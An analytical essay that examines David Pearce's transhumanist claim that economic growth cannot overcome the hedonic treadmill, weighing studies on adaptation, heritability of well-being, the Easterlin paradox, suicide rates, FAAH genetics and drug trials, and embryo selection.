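# David Pearce and the transhumanist argument that economic growth cannot overcome the hedonic treadmill

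## What do Pearce and like-minded transhumanists claim about wealth and happiness?

The British philosopher David Pearce argues that people could become many times richer without becoming much happier, because their brains return them to a largely inherited level of mood. He is a transhumanist, part of a loose movement to improve the human body and mind with technology. According to his entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he studied philosophy at Brasenose College, Oxford, and founded the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+) with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998.

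Pearce's best-known work is *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a long manifesto on his website. In it he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eliminate unpleasant experience in all sentient life, including animals. He expects the last such experience on Earth to occur well before the end of the fourth millennium. *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), named after his programme to end involuntary suffering through biotechnology, is a shorter text based on talks he gave at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and at a conference on happiness. It contains his clearest statement of the argument that economic growth cannot overcome the hedonic treadmill.

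### Adaptation and the set-point

Pearce combines two ideas from psychology. The first is that the effect of good and bad events on mood fades over time, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation or the hedonic treadmill. Its classic statement is Brickman and Campbell's *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971), which compares it to sensory adaptation. A person in a bakery stops noticing the smell after a few minutes, and a person who gets a raise similarly stops enjoying it, because people judge what they have against what they had before. They also judge it against what others have. Luhmann's *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well Being* gives the example of a salary that feels good because it is higher than the last one, or bad because it is lower than a co-worker's. Brickman and Campbell called pleasure, as a goal, "an ever-receding illusion". They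 described giving up evaluative judgements altogether as the way off the treadmill.

The other idea is the hedonic set-point, the level around which a person's mood fluctuates and to which adaptation returns it. Brickman and Campbell assumed that people drift back to neutral, but adaptation alone does not explain why one person's level is higher than another's. Lykken and Tellegen proposed a genetic cause in *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996). They estimated from a study of twins that the heritability of the stable part of well-being approaches 80 percent. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences.

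Pearce's argument needs both the idea that adaptation returns mood to a baseline and the idea that genes largely set that baseline. Either could be true without the other. Everyone might adapt completely and return to the same neutral mood, so that genes would not explain who is happy. Or people might inherit different temperaments and still all grow happier as their lives improved. In 1995 Pearce was already writing about negative feedback mechanisms in the brain and about people with high "hedonic set-points", and by 2007 he was citing twin studies. His website also keeps a copy of a 1996 New York Times report on Lykken and Tellegen's study.

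### The argument step by step

Pearce writes as a pamphleteer and does not number his premises, but his texts support this reconstruction:

1. Moods adapt. In the manifesto Pearce writes that feedback in the nervous system would leave most people bored, depressed or anxious from time to time even in a new Garden of Eden. Lottery winners, newlyweds and footballers who score a hat-trick in a cup final are his examples of people whose joy does not last.
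2. The baseline is largely inherited and has a ceiling. Pearce explains this by natural selection. In an interview with Manon Verchot, *Abolitionist Bioethics* (2014), he contrasts a serenely happy mother with an anxious one who worries endlessly about threats to her children. In the ancestral environment, he argues, the anxious mother would typically have left more copies of her genes.
3. Economic growth changes only circumstances. The same goes for political reform and for most technology. Pearce's word for this whole approach is "Peripheralism": people chase the things they expect to make them happy and leave alone the brain systems that produce the happiness.
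4. So growth cannot lift mood durably. In 1995 Pearce wrote that "piecemeal political and economic reform" cannot overcome this biology. Unless genes or drugs reset the brain's "emotional thermostat", he added, even the greatest triumphs "turn to ashes".
5. People can change their biology. Pearce's main evidence is hyperthymia, a rare and lasting temperament of high mood without mania. Hyperthymic people are often energetic and productive, so a human brain can evidently run at that level. Drugs, electrodes and gene editing are the tools he considers for bringing others up to it.
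6. So people must change their biology if they want suffering to end.

The "must" in the last step depends on a goal, and Pearce argues for one in two ways. His practical argument is that people already spend much of their lives trying to be happy, mostly by methods that don't work, so they have reason to use one that does. His ethical argument is that agony is bad for whoever feels it, and that other people's agony matters no less than one's own.

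The argument is weakest where it concludes from an inherited baseline that growth cannot make people happier. That follows only if the baseline stays the same when circumstances improve, and some of Pearce's own remarks suggest that it may not. In the 2007 talk he grants that prolonged, uncontrollable stress can lower a person's set-point, though he adds that this is harder than it sounds. If so, an economy that spares people that kind of stress should leave them with higher set-points than they would otherwise have had. He also told the journalist Katherine Power, in *The End of Suffering* (2006), that diet and exercise cannot take anyone above their genetic ceiling but that many people never reach it. Growth could still bring those people closer to their ceiling, though Pearce does not estimate how far below it they are. Treating growth and biology as separate routes to happiness also seems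 a little odd, since rich economies pay for most of the biomedical research he wants.

### Two conclusions about growth

Pearce draws two conclusions from this argument, and in the 2007 talk he passes from one to the other within a single paragraph.

Pearce's weaker conclusion is that growth alone will not abolish suffering. He hedges, saying that economic growth will not do it, "or at least not on its own", and that the set-point is "partially" heritable. This conclusion would be true even if growth removed nine tenths of the suffering in the world, because rich people still grieve, fall ill and envy their neighbours.

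Pearce also draws a stronger conclusion, that growth will not raise average well-being much above that of hunter-gatherers. Even if people got everything futurists have asked for, including eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence, he sees "no evidence" that their lives would on average feel significantly better than those of their hunter-gatherer ancestors, or of a New Guinea tribesman today, unless the brain's reward pathways were also enriched. He admits this is hard to prove without sophisticated brain scanning, but cites suicide rates as support.

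Suicide rates are weak support for this claim because they reflect the state of the most desperate people and may indicate little about average happiness. Pearce also notes that suicide rates typically fall in wartime, which he takes as a sign that a set-point is hard to lower. But if the rate can fall while life is getting worse, a lower rate is poor evidence that life has improved.

Pearce has made such claims for decades. In 1995 he wrote that any conceivable environmental reform "will invariably fail" to overturn the treadmill. In *Utopian Neuroscience* (2008) he claimed that none of the things transhumanists most want, such as unlimited lifespan and superintelligence, will make people significantly happier in the long run unless people also redesign the treadmill. In 2014 he told Verchot that economic growth is important but that material abundance cannot "cheat" the treadmill's feedback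 mechanisms. He added that most lottery winners are back at their old level of well-being six months later.

The two conclusions have different practical implications. Someone who accepts only that growth alone cannot overcome the hedonic treadmill has a reason to fund biology as well as growth. Accepting the comparison with hunter-gatherers gives a reason to think that the last two centuries of growth did very little for how people feel.

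### Why Pearce would move the set-point and keep the treadmill

Pearce wants to keep the hedonic treadmill but raise the level of happiness that people return to. He calls this recalibration.

In the 2014 interview Pearce uses a scale from -10, suicidal despair, to +10, indescribable joy. Hedonic zero is the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experience, and he places most people's set-points slightly above or below it. If a woman's mood ranges from -3 to +5, with a midpoint of +1, raising everything by seven points gives her a range of +4 to +12 and a midpoint of +8. A mood of +12 is above the top of today's scale, which is part of what Pearce has in mind. A quarrel with a friend that used to take her from +1 to -2 now takes her from +8 to +5. She still loses three points, so she has the same signal that something is wrong and the same reason to make up. But because her mood never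 drops below zero, she never suffers in Pearce's terms.

Pearce calls this kind of motivational system "gradients of bliss". He has suggested more extravagant ranges himself, +90 to +100 in 2014 and +70 to +100 in *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, an essay from July 2026.

Pearce would keep the ups and downs of mood because they carry information. He argues that intelligent behaviour depends on sensitivity to differences between better and worse, not on the absolute level. Someone with an electrode permanently stimulating the pleasure centres would feel equally good whatever happened, and would have little motive to look after a child. In online remarks collected under the heading *January* (2026), Pearce adds that uniform bliss would mean giving up the signalling role of mood, perhaps by handing it to machines, and calls this more radical than what he proposes. Keeping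 the differences also lets people keep their tastes, so someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still do so while enjoying both more.

Critics answer that happiness is relative, so the dips would become the new suffering. People would get used to +8 as they get used to a bigger house. Pearce replies by pointing to chronic depression. Some people feel bad for years with no good spells to compare them with, and a few say they cannot imagine what happiness is like. Their misery does not come from contrast, so mood must have a level of its own. This is a good reply, but it conflicts with Brickman and Campbell's view that all reactions are relative to earlier experience. If they were right about that, the critics would be right about recalibration. Pearce can therefore use the treadmill against economic growth only if it does not depend entirely on comparison with earlier experience.

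Pearce is less certain that a dip in pleasure can do everything that pain now does. In *Objections*, a set of replies he later added to the manifesto, he allows that certain acts of judgement or self-examination might require real unpleasantness, and that the project may then appeal to fewer people.

### Negative utilitarianism

Pearce is a negative utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians give moral priority to reducing suffering, and some of them care about nothing else. In an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), Pearce accepts the label "lexical", which means that happiness counts only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. The standard objection is that a painless end of the world would end suffering. Pearce disclaims any such plan, though he thinks non-existence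 would have been better than life as evolution made it. Few philosophers agree with him. Philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported the theory. The Center for Reducing Suffering has published a point-by-point reply that accuses Ord of making misleading claims about negative utilitarianism. Pearce says he writes so much about bliss because boredom, disappointment and faint regret are also forms of suffering, so a world without any suffering would be a very happy one.

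Pearce worries that discussing this theory distracts from the abolitionist project and may even harm it, and he insists that the project does not depend on the theory. He writes in *Objections* that there is "no need to turn utilitarian" and that an absence of malice is enough. A classical utilitarian can support the project, and so can a Buddhist or a doctor who takes seriously the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. Bostrom similarly told Power that one need not share Pearce's utilitarianism, or even think that all suffering is bad, to agree that a huge amount of it is unnecessary.

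They are plainly right about growth, because whether wealth improves mood is a factual question that no ethical theory can settle. The theory matters more when ending suffering conflicts with something else people value. Unlike most people, a negative utilitarian will give up a great deal of happiness to prevent a little agony.

### Others who doubt growth

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reaches similar recommendations through a different argument. In *Happiness Studies* (2008), he notes that average happiness in a typical country has stayed about the same while real incomes rose several-fold, and he concludes that the pursuit of growth "may be illusory". Like Pearce, he thinks genes largely determine set-points, and he calls for research on brain stimulation and genetic engineering.

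But Ng gives three reasons why growth disappoints, and Pearce shares only one of them, adaptation. The other two are environmental damage and relative standing. People care how their income compares with other people's, and they cannot all move up the ranking at once. Neither of these two causes depends on a biological ceiling on mood, and governments can act on both without altering anyone's genome. Ng therefore recommends higher taxes on income and pollution, and more public spending on things that do affect happiness. Pearce said in 1995 that this sort of reform, which changes people's environment rather than their biology, would invariably fail. Unlike Pearce, Ng wants to maximise net happiness without giving special priority to relieving suffering.

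Ng is also more careful than Pearce about the survey data behind the case against growth. He argues that people today may need to feel much happier than their grandparents did before they rate themselves eight out of ten. In his worked example, average happiness more than triples over fifty years while the average survey answer stays at 7.5. He is less careful about the remedy, genetic engineering, whose risks he calls "negligible and avoidable". He supports this claim mainly by comparing those risks with that of environmental catastrophe, and offers no evidence about the genetics itself.

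The philosopher Mark Walker makes a more modest proposal than Pearce's in *Happy-People-Pills for All* (2013). He wants to develop drugs that would give everyone something like the cheerful temperament that the luckiest people are born with. His case does not require superhuman bliss or the end of all suffering.

Bostrom partly agrees with Pearce. He told Power that in the long run, direct changes to the brain will do vastly more for well-being than any change to the environment could. Growth could still do some lasting good on this view. He also advised caution with paradise-engineering for now, because even jealousy and sadness have natural functions, and people who carelessly reduce them could end up in a sterile world.

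## Does the evidence show that growth cannot raise happiness?

Pearce's case against growth depends on how completely people adapt to changes in their lives. In the 2007 talk he says that people are typically about as happy six months after an accident makes them quadriplegic as they were before it. This popular belief goes back to a small 1978 study, which does not support it.

### How far people adapt

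In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

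The lottery result fits Pearce's view, although a comparison of 22 people with 22 others could easily miss a modest effect. The accident victims, however, were nearly a point less happy than the controls, which does not fit his view. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, note that people often misquote the study. Brickman and his colleagues thought the accident victims' answers were "less supportive of adaptation level theory", and added only that the victims seemed less unhappy than one might have expected. They also had no ratings from before the accidents, so they could not have observed anyone returning to their earlier level of happiness.

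Later researchers used panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, before and after an event. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas followed 679 Germans from about seven years before they became disabled to about seven years after. Their ratings of their life satisfaction dropped and then recovered very little. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), Oswald and Powdthavee found that disabled people in Britain adapted more, but still regained only about 30 to 50 percent of the satisfaction they had lost. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and three colleagues studied 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that people who lost a job did not fully recover their life satisfaction even after finding another.

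The best evidence on good fortune comes from a Swedish lottery study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), in which Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Chance decides who wins, so a lasting difference between winners and similar players must come from the money. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade.

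The Swedish lottery winners' gains in happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than their gains in life satisfaction, which gives Pearce's argument some support. He is mainly concerned with affect, or how people feel from moment to moment, and someone can judge that her life is going well without feeling more cheerful. Most studies of income measure life satisfaction, so they test his claims only indirectly.

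In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), the psychologists Diener, Lucas and Scollon accepted that people adapt, but argued that most people's baseline is above neutral, that people differ in how much they adapt, and that baselines can change. In one German panel, about a quarter of people had significantly different life satisfaction after 17 years than at the start. People therefore often adapt only partly, while Pearce's argument requires nearly complete adaptation.

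### Why heritability sets no ceiling

Lykken and Tellegen's figure of 80 percent applies only to the part of well-being that stays stable over many years. They found a correlation of 0.50 between a person's own scores about a decade apart. The correlation between one identical twin's score and the other's a decade later was 0.40, which is 80 percent of 0.50.

Estimates for well-being at a single moment are much lower. Meike Bartels's 2015 meta-analysis, *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, put heritability at 36 percent for well-being and 32 percent for life satisfaction. Part of the gap is noise, since a bad mood on the day of the survey counts as an environmental influence. Pearce's 2007 description of the set-point as "partially" heritable is fair.

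But even a heritability of 80 percent would put no limit on a population's average. Suppose a person's well-being is

P = μ + G + E

where μ is the population's average, G is how far her genes move her from that average, and E is how far her circumstances do. If genes and circumstances vary independently, heritability is

h² = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

The average μ does not appear in this formula, so a change that made everyone two points happier would raise μ by two without changing heritability.

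Height is the standard example of a highly heritable trait that still changes with living conditions. Its heritability is around 80 percent in rich countries, yet average height rose almost everywhere over the twentieth century. The NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, a network of health researchers, estimated in *A Century of Trends in Adult Human Height* (2016) that South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born in 1896. Genes cannot change that much in a hundred years, so better food and health must explain most of the gain. Lykken and Tellegen wrote that perhaps "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller", a remark Lykken later disowned. Although an adult cannot grow taller by trying, a country can raise the average height of its population.

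Pearce could reply that height has stopped rising in some rich countries, so biology may impose a ceiling. Happiness may have a ceiling too, but researchers discovered the plateau in height by measuring people over decades, and no twin study could have revealed it. Finding out whether happiness has a similar plateau also requires data on national trends.

### The dispute over national income

The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but that Americans had not grown steadily happier as the country grew richer. The modern version of this Easterlin paradox concerns long-run trends in many countries. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) explain it by social comparison, the concern with relative standing that Ng also blames.

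This explanation does not require an inherited set-point. Set-point theories are consistent with Easterlin's view, as Prati and Senik note, but he did not explicitly endorse them. So even if the paradox holds, Pearce's biological explanation of it could be wrong.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They argued that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount, whether from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. According to *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), they found a strong positive relationship between the two over time in every country they considered except the United States.

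*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) tested whether growth raises happiness, using more than 1.5 million Gallup World Poll interviews from 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, their worst possible life, to 10, their best. Across individuals, each additional unit of log income was associated with 0.4 more points on the ladder. When the paper followed countries over time, it found that well-being rose with growth in low-income and middle-income countries, but it found no statistically significant effect in high-income countries.

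Oparina and colleagues stress that their estimates for rich countries are very imprecise. The estimate is 1.2 points per unit of log income before most of the controls are added and 0.27 after all of them are, and the margin of error around each is wide enough to include both zero and an effect more than twice the 0.4 found among individuals. The controls are also debatable. They include healthy life expectancy, social support and freedom from corruption, and if growth improves any of these, holding them constant hides part of its effect. Oparina and colleagues say their data cannot settle whether growth improves them.

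O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends the paradox and objects to this method. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so yearly data can link it to income even if people end up no happier than they were before the recession. He recommends estimating each country's long-run trends in income and happiness, over at least ten years and preferably longer, and then checking whether happiness rose more in the countries that grew faster. He and Easterlin did this for up to 123 countries and found no meaningful relationship, even among poorer ones. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell.

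O'Connor also treats 13 formerly communist countries separately because their surveys began only after their economies had collapsed, so their figures capture a recovery. Eight of the 13 are in the upper-middle-income group studied by Oparina and colleagues, who acknowledge that this may explain the strong effect they found in that group.

O'Connor is less persuasive about the size of the effect. He writes that even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. The effect is larger than it sounds, because a century of such growth would make a country about 2.7 times richer than it would otherwise have been, an increase of one unit of log income. A gain of one point per unit is more than double the 0.4 that Oparina and colleagues found among individuals. O'Connor's better argument is that the relationship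 is statistically insignificant in both rich and poor countries, so the true figure could be zero.

O'Connor's defence of Easterlin helps Pearce less than it might seem to. He insists that happiness can rise durably, and reports that it did rise in most countries with long-run data. He doubts only that growth caused the rise. Easterlin himself attributed gains in happiness to full employment and the social safety net. Pearce predicted that reforms of this kind would invariably fail.

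### Correcting for how people use the scale

There may also be a problem with the surveys themselves. Ng suspected that people raise their standards for a high score as their lives improve, and Prati and Senik have tried to measure by how much. They use old American polls that asked people to rate both their present life and their life five years earlier. Their correction works like this:

1. Take the average answer in one survey. In 1959 it was 6.58.
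2. Look up how people later rated the same period. In 1964, Americans put their lives of five years earlier at 5.92.
3. Remove the error due to memory. Prati and Senik questioned 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, which is too short a time for standards to change much. People remembered their earlier rating as 0.12 points too low. Adding this back turns 5.92 into 6.04.
4. Attribute the remaining gap to the scale. If a life worth 6.58 in 1959 was worth only 6.04 in 1964, each step on the ladder had come to stand for 6.58 / 6.04 = 1.09 times as much satisfaction.
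5. Convert the new answer to the old scale. The 1964 average of 6.81 becomes 6.81 × 1.09, or about 7.4.

Repeating this for each five-year period up to 2008 and multiplying the results gives a satisfaction level about 2.5 times that of 1959. GDP per person almost tripled in the same years. The 2.5 figure assumes that the bottom of the ladder stayed fixed while the top rose. If the whole ladder moved up, satisfaction roughly doubled. The uncorrected answers show no clear trend once one allows for two switches from one series of polls to another.

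The correction assumes that people remember how they felt, which Pearce would deny. Easterlin argued that they remember their circumstances instead. Someone in 1964 might recall the smaller house she had in 1959, judge it by her new standards and conclude that she must have been less happy. She would then give the same survey answers as someone who had become happier, even if she had not. Prati and Senik concede that no study has separated the two explanations, and they expect that both are partly true. Small errors in memory also compound over half a century. If people's memories were off by 0.6 points instead of 0.12, the 9 percent stretch between 1959 and 1964 would shrink to 1 percent, though Prati and Senik would still find a clear rise in happiness by 2008.

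Some evidence suggests that the scale does move. Ukrainians gave about the same average answer in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Either they had adapted completely to a war within two years or their idea of a good life had become more modest, and the second seems much more plausible. The corrected average falls by almost two points. When presenting an earlier version of the work, Prati and Senik (2024) also reported asking Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years. It had risen for 41 percent and fallen for 20 percent.

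The American series stops in 2008, so it cannot be used to assess more recent concerns. According to Brookings' *The paradox of unhappy growth* (2026), American well-being has declined for decades despite strong growth.

### What a tenfold income would add

If satisfaction rises by b points for each unit of log income, multiplying everyone's income by ten adds b × ln(10), or about 2.3 × b points. Whether growth can raise happiness therefore depends almost entirely on b.

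| Value of b | Where it comes from | Gain from doubling income | Gain from tenfold income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The paradox in its strictest form | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | Rich countries over time, all controls (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | Differences between individuals (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | Largest long-run estimate, converted from O'Connor | 0.7 | 2.3 |

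With b at 0.4, a tenfold rise in income would add 0.9 points out of 10. In German data from the 1980s that Prati and Senik analysed, becoming unemployed lowered life satisfaction by about 0.8 points. Making a whole country ten times richer would thus help the average person about as much as avoiding the loss of a job, which is a real gain but a small one for so much money.

The figure of 0.4 may be too high for this purpose, because it comes from comparing different people at one time. When Oparina and colleagues followed the same people over the years in Britain, Australia and Germany, b was between a quarter and a half of its size in ordinary comparisons. Reducing 0.4 to the same extent would cut the gain from a tenfold rise in income to between 0.2 and 0.5 points. But they also note that the Swedish lottery study found an effect remarkably similar in size to their simplest estimate.

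Mood seems to rise with income much as life satisfaction does. In *The Price of Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) found that both rose almost in a straight line with log income among Americans earning from $10,000 to more than $500,000 a year. This makes it harder for Pearce to dismiss the income data as people's opinions about their lives. But the study again compares people at one time, and social comparison could explain the result.

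### Suicide rates

Pearce's evidence that modern people are no happier than hunter-gatherers is the suicide rate, but recent trends do not support his claim. In *Suicide Worldwide in 2019*, the World Health Organization reported that the global age-adjusted rate had fallen by 36 percent since 2000. Incomes grew quickly in much of the world over those years. In the Americas, however, the rate rose by 17 percent, and it rose in the United States even as the country grew richer.

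Neither trend is strong evidence about average mood. Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by about 70 percent after the country began banning the most poisonous pesticides, and the bans presumably didn't do this by making people happier. If Pearce keeps using suicide rates to measure happiness, he has to accept that the world has improved a good deal since 2000. Without that measure, he has little direct evidence for the comparison with hunter-gatherers, since nobody surveyed them.

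### Which of Pearce's conclusions holds up

The evidence supports Pearce's weaker conclusion, that growth alone will not abolish suffering, whichever side of the Easterlin dispute is right. In high-income countries the average answer on Gallup's ladder is 6.7, with a standard deviation of 1.94. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 8 percent of people would be below 4. If growth added 0.9 points to everyone's score, that share would fall to about 3 percent. Many people would be spared a bad life, but tens of millions would still have one. If growth adds nothing, the share stays at 8 percent.

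Pearce's stronger conclusion, that growth will leave average well-being much where it was among hunter-gatherers, does not have this kind of support. It requires b to be close to zero in poor countries as well as rich ones, and for mood as well as life satisfaction. O'Connor's trends are consistent with that, but Oparina and colleagues' results for poor countries are evidence against it, and the Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied a decade later. The case for his conclusion is strongest in rich countries, where the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either no gain or a large one.

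## Could changing human biology do better?

By a mid-range estimate, making a rich country ten times richer would raise life satisfaction by about 0.9 points out of 10, so a biological treatment would not have to be very powerful to do better. But its effect would have to last, and Pearce cannot yet point to a treatment that has permanently raised the mood of healthy people.

### Electrodes, drugs and genes

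In *The Abolitionist Project* Pearce ranks three ways of changing the brain by how likely societies are to adopt them, and he puts "wireheading" last. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly through implanted electrodes. Pearce says it is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. If so, it would stop the hedonic treadmill altogether. In remarks on his website, HedWeb (2026), he quotes a case report from 2022 in which doctors set off an ecstatic state by stimulating a patient's dorsal anterior insula, a region deep in the brain.

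Pearce rejects stimulating the brain with electrodes because constant bliss would make people indifferent to what happens around them. He told Joy in 2025 that starving rats will cross an electrified grid to stimulate their own reward systems but not to reach food.

Pearce considers designer drugs a better option. Today's recreational drugs trigger the brain's negative feedback, so the pleasure wears off. He imagines a drug whose users would settle on a steady dose, as nicotine users do, instead of taking more and more. He believes chemists can solve the technical problems but does not try to show how. His main objection is that everyone would have to take the drugs from birth until death, and he thinks it would be better to be born with a happy temperament.

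That is why he prefers genetic change. He would make hyperthymia universal, and might later give people extra copies of the genes that promote it. But he also values drugs because their effects are easy to reverse, which is not true of a genetic change made before birth.

### Jo Cameron

Pearce's best human example is Jo Cameron. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) described her case without naming her. Doctors in Inverness noticed her at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She often realised she had burned herself only when she smelled the burn. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

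Cameron's body is slow to break down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that people produce naturally. An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks it down. She has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active, and she is missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 percent more anandamide than the average of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related substances.

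In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues worked out how the missing DNA affects the enzyme. When they cut the same stretch out of one of the two copies in human kidney cells, the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. FAAH-OUT seems to keep the FAAH gene active by preventing chemical tags from building up on it.

The researchers also compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women. In her cells, 797 genes were at least twice as active and 348 were less than half as active. One of the more active genes, BDNF, has antidepressant effects, which might help explain her mood. But any woman would differ from four strangers in the activity of many genes, and gene activity in skin cells is a poor guide to activity in the brain.

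The evidence that the mutations reduce Cameron's pain is better than the evidence that they make her happy. Her son has the FAAH-OUT deletion and is partly insensitive to pain, while her mother and daughter lack it and feel pain normally. Habib and colleagues reported no such comparison for mood. They described her as happy and optimistic, but the questionnaires count symptoms, so a score of zero shows that she is not anxious or depressed but is little evidence of how good she feels.

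The common FAAH variant cannot explain much by itself. It accounts for 26 percent of copies of the gene, so about 45 percent of people have at least one, and few of them resemble Cameron. Pearce wants researchers to sequence the genomes of other extremely happy people and their close relatives, which would be a good way to find out whether the relatives who share a mutation also share the mood.

### Drugs that block FAAH

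Drug companies were trying to block FAAH long before anyone described Cameron, and their trials partly test whether other people could acquire her temperament. The results are mostly disappointing. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which 16 healthy volunteers took an FAAH inhibitor for ten days and 29 took a placebo. The drug raised anandamide in the blood tenfold, far more than Cameron's 70 percent increase. It made the volunteers less reactive to stress but did not change their baseline mood.

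This is nearly the opposite of recalibration, since the drug reduced one kind of low and left the baseline unchanged. Ten days may have been too short to shift it. Cameron has had her mutations since before birth, and they may have affected how her brain developed. If so, a drug for adults would not reproduce her temperament, but changing an embryo's genes might.

Longer trials in patients have not gone much better:

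| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Depression | Scores fell by 5.2 points on the drug and 5.0 on placebo |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 282 people | No significant benefit |
| Social anxiety | Some improvement, but no significant benefit on the main measure |
| Autism | No benefit on the main measures, less anxiety on one secondary measure |
| Knee pain from arthritis | No effective pain relief |

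A weak dose is unlikely to explain the drug's failure in depression. Patients took 25 milligrams a day, which in an earlier study raised anandamide in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord about 41-fold. *The efficacy of elevating anandamide via inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase* (Mayo, Gauffin and colleagues, 2025) reports another PTSD trial, in which 100 patients received either the same drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and everyone had online therapy from week five. Both groups improved, but the drug made no difference to PTSD symptoms, anxiety, depression or sleep.

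The most promising application was cannabis dependence, where treatment reduced use in an early trial in men. According to *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*, a later trial with 228 people found no reduction in self-reported use compared with placebo.

In a trial in Rennes in January 2016, healthy volunteers took repeated doses of an FAAH inhibitor called BIA 10-2474. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, reported serious adverse events in six of them. One died after bleeding in the brain. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* recounts that American and European regulators investigated for nearly 18 months and concluded that the compound had damaged other targets. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm,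 so the death is not evidence that low FAAH activity is dangerous. It does show that a drug can do serious damage even after earlier groups of volunteers have taken it safely.

### A dozen genes or thousands of variants

Pearce suggests on HedWeb that modifying "a dozen or so genes" could "defang and even trivialise unpleasant experience". His list includes FAAH, FAAH-OUT, BDNF and SCN9A, a gene involved in pain signals. He concedes that mood depends on many genes and that one gene can affect many traits, and he calls these "huge challenges".

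Studies of ordinary people show how hard it would be to raise well-being by changing human biology. Bartels, van de Weijer and colleagues (2026), in *Epigenome-wide association study meta-analysis of wellbeing*, note that the largest genetic study they draw on found more than 300 places in the genome linked to well-being, which together explain about 1 percent of the differences between people. Even if the common FAAH variant explained all of that 1 percent, each copy would change a person's well-being by only about 0.16 standard deviations. *The shared genetic basis of mood instability and psychiatric disorders* estimates that about 10,400 variants influence mood instability, a related trait.

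Pearce could still be right. Thousands of common variants influence height, yet a single rare mutation can cause dwarfism. Similarly, a few rare mutations might have large effects on mood that studies of common variants would miss. But Pearce needs evidence that changing his dozen genes would have such effects, and his main human evidence for lasting happiness is Cameron.

Another problem is that choosing gene variants only for their effect on mood could unintentionally raise or lower the risk of schizophrenia. About 9,400 of the variants that influence mood instability also influence schizophrenia. Some raise both, while others raise one and lower the other.

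### Choosing among embryos

Parents could also use genetics without editing anything, by creating several embryos through IVF and implanting the one with the best polygenic score. This is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many variants. How much they would gain depends on R², the share of the differences between people that the score explains. With ten embryos, the expected gain in standard deviations is about

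1.54 × √(R²/2)

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Halving R² allows for siblings differing less in their genes than unrelated people do. If R² is 2 percent, √(0.02/2) is 0.1, and multiplying that by 1.54 gives a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations.

Current scores for well-being are worse than that. Bartels and colleagues tested one such score on 2,078 Dutch people and found that it explained 0.43 percent of the variance. The table converts the gains into points on Gallup's ladder, using the standard deviation of 1.94 for high-income countries.

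| R² | What the score would capture | Gain in standard deviations | Gain on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | What the score tested in the Netherlands captures | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 2% | The worked example | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 36% | All inherited differences, using Bartels's 2015 estimate | 0.65 | 1.3 |

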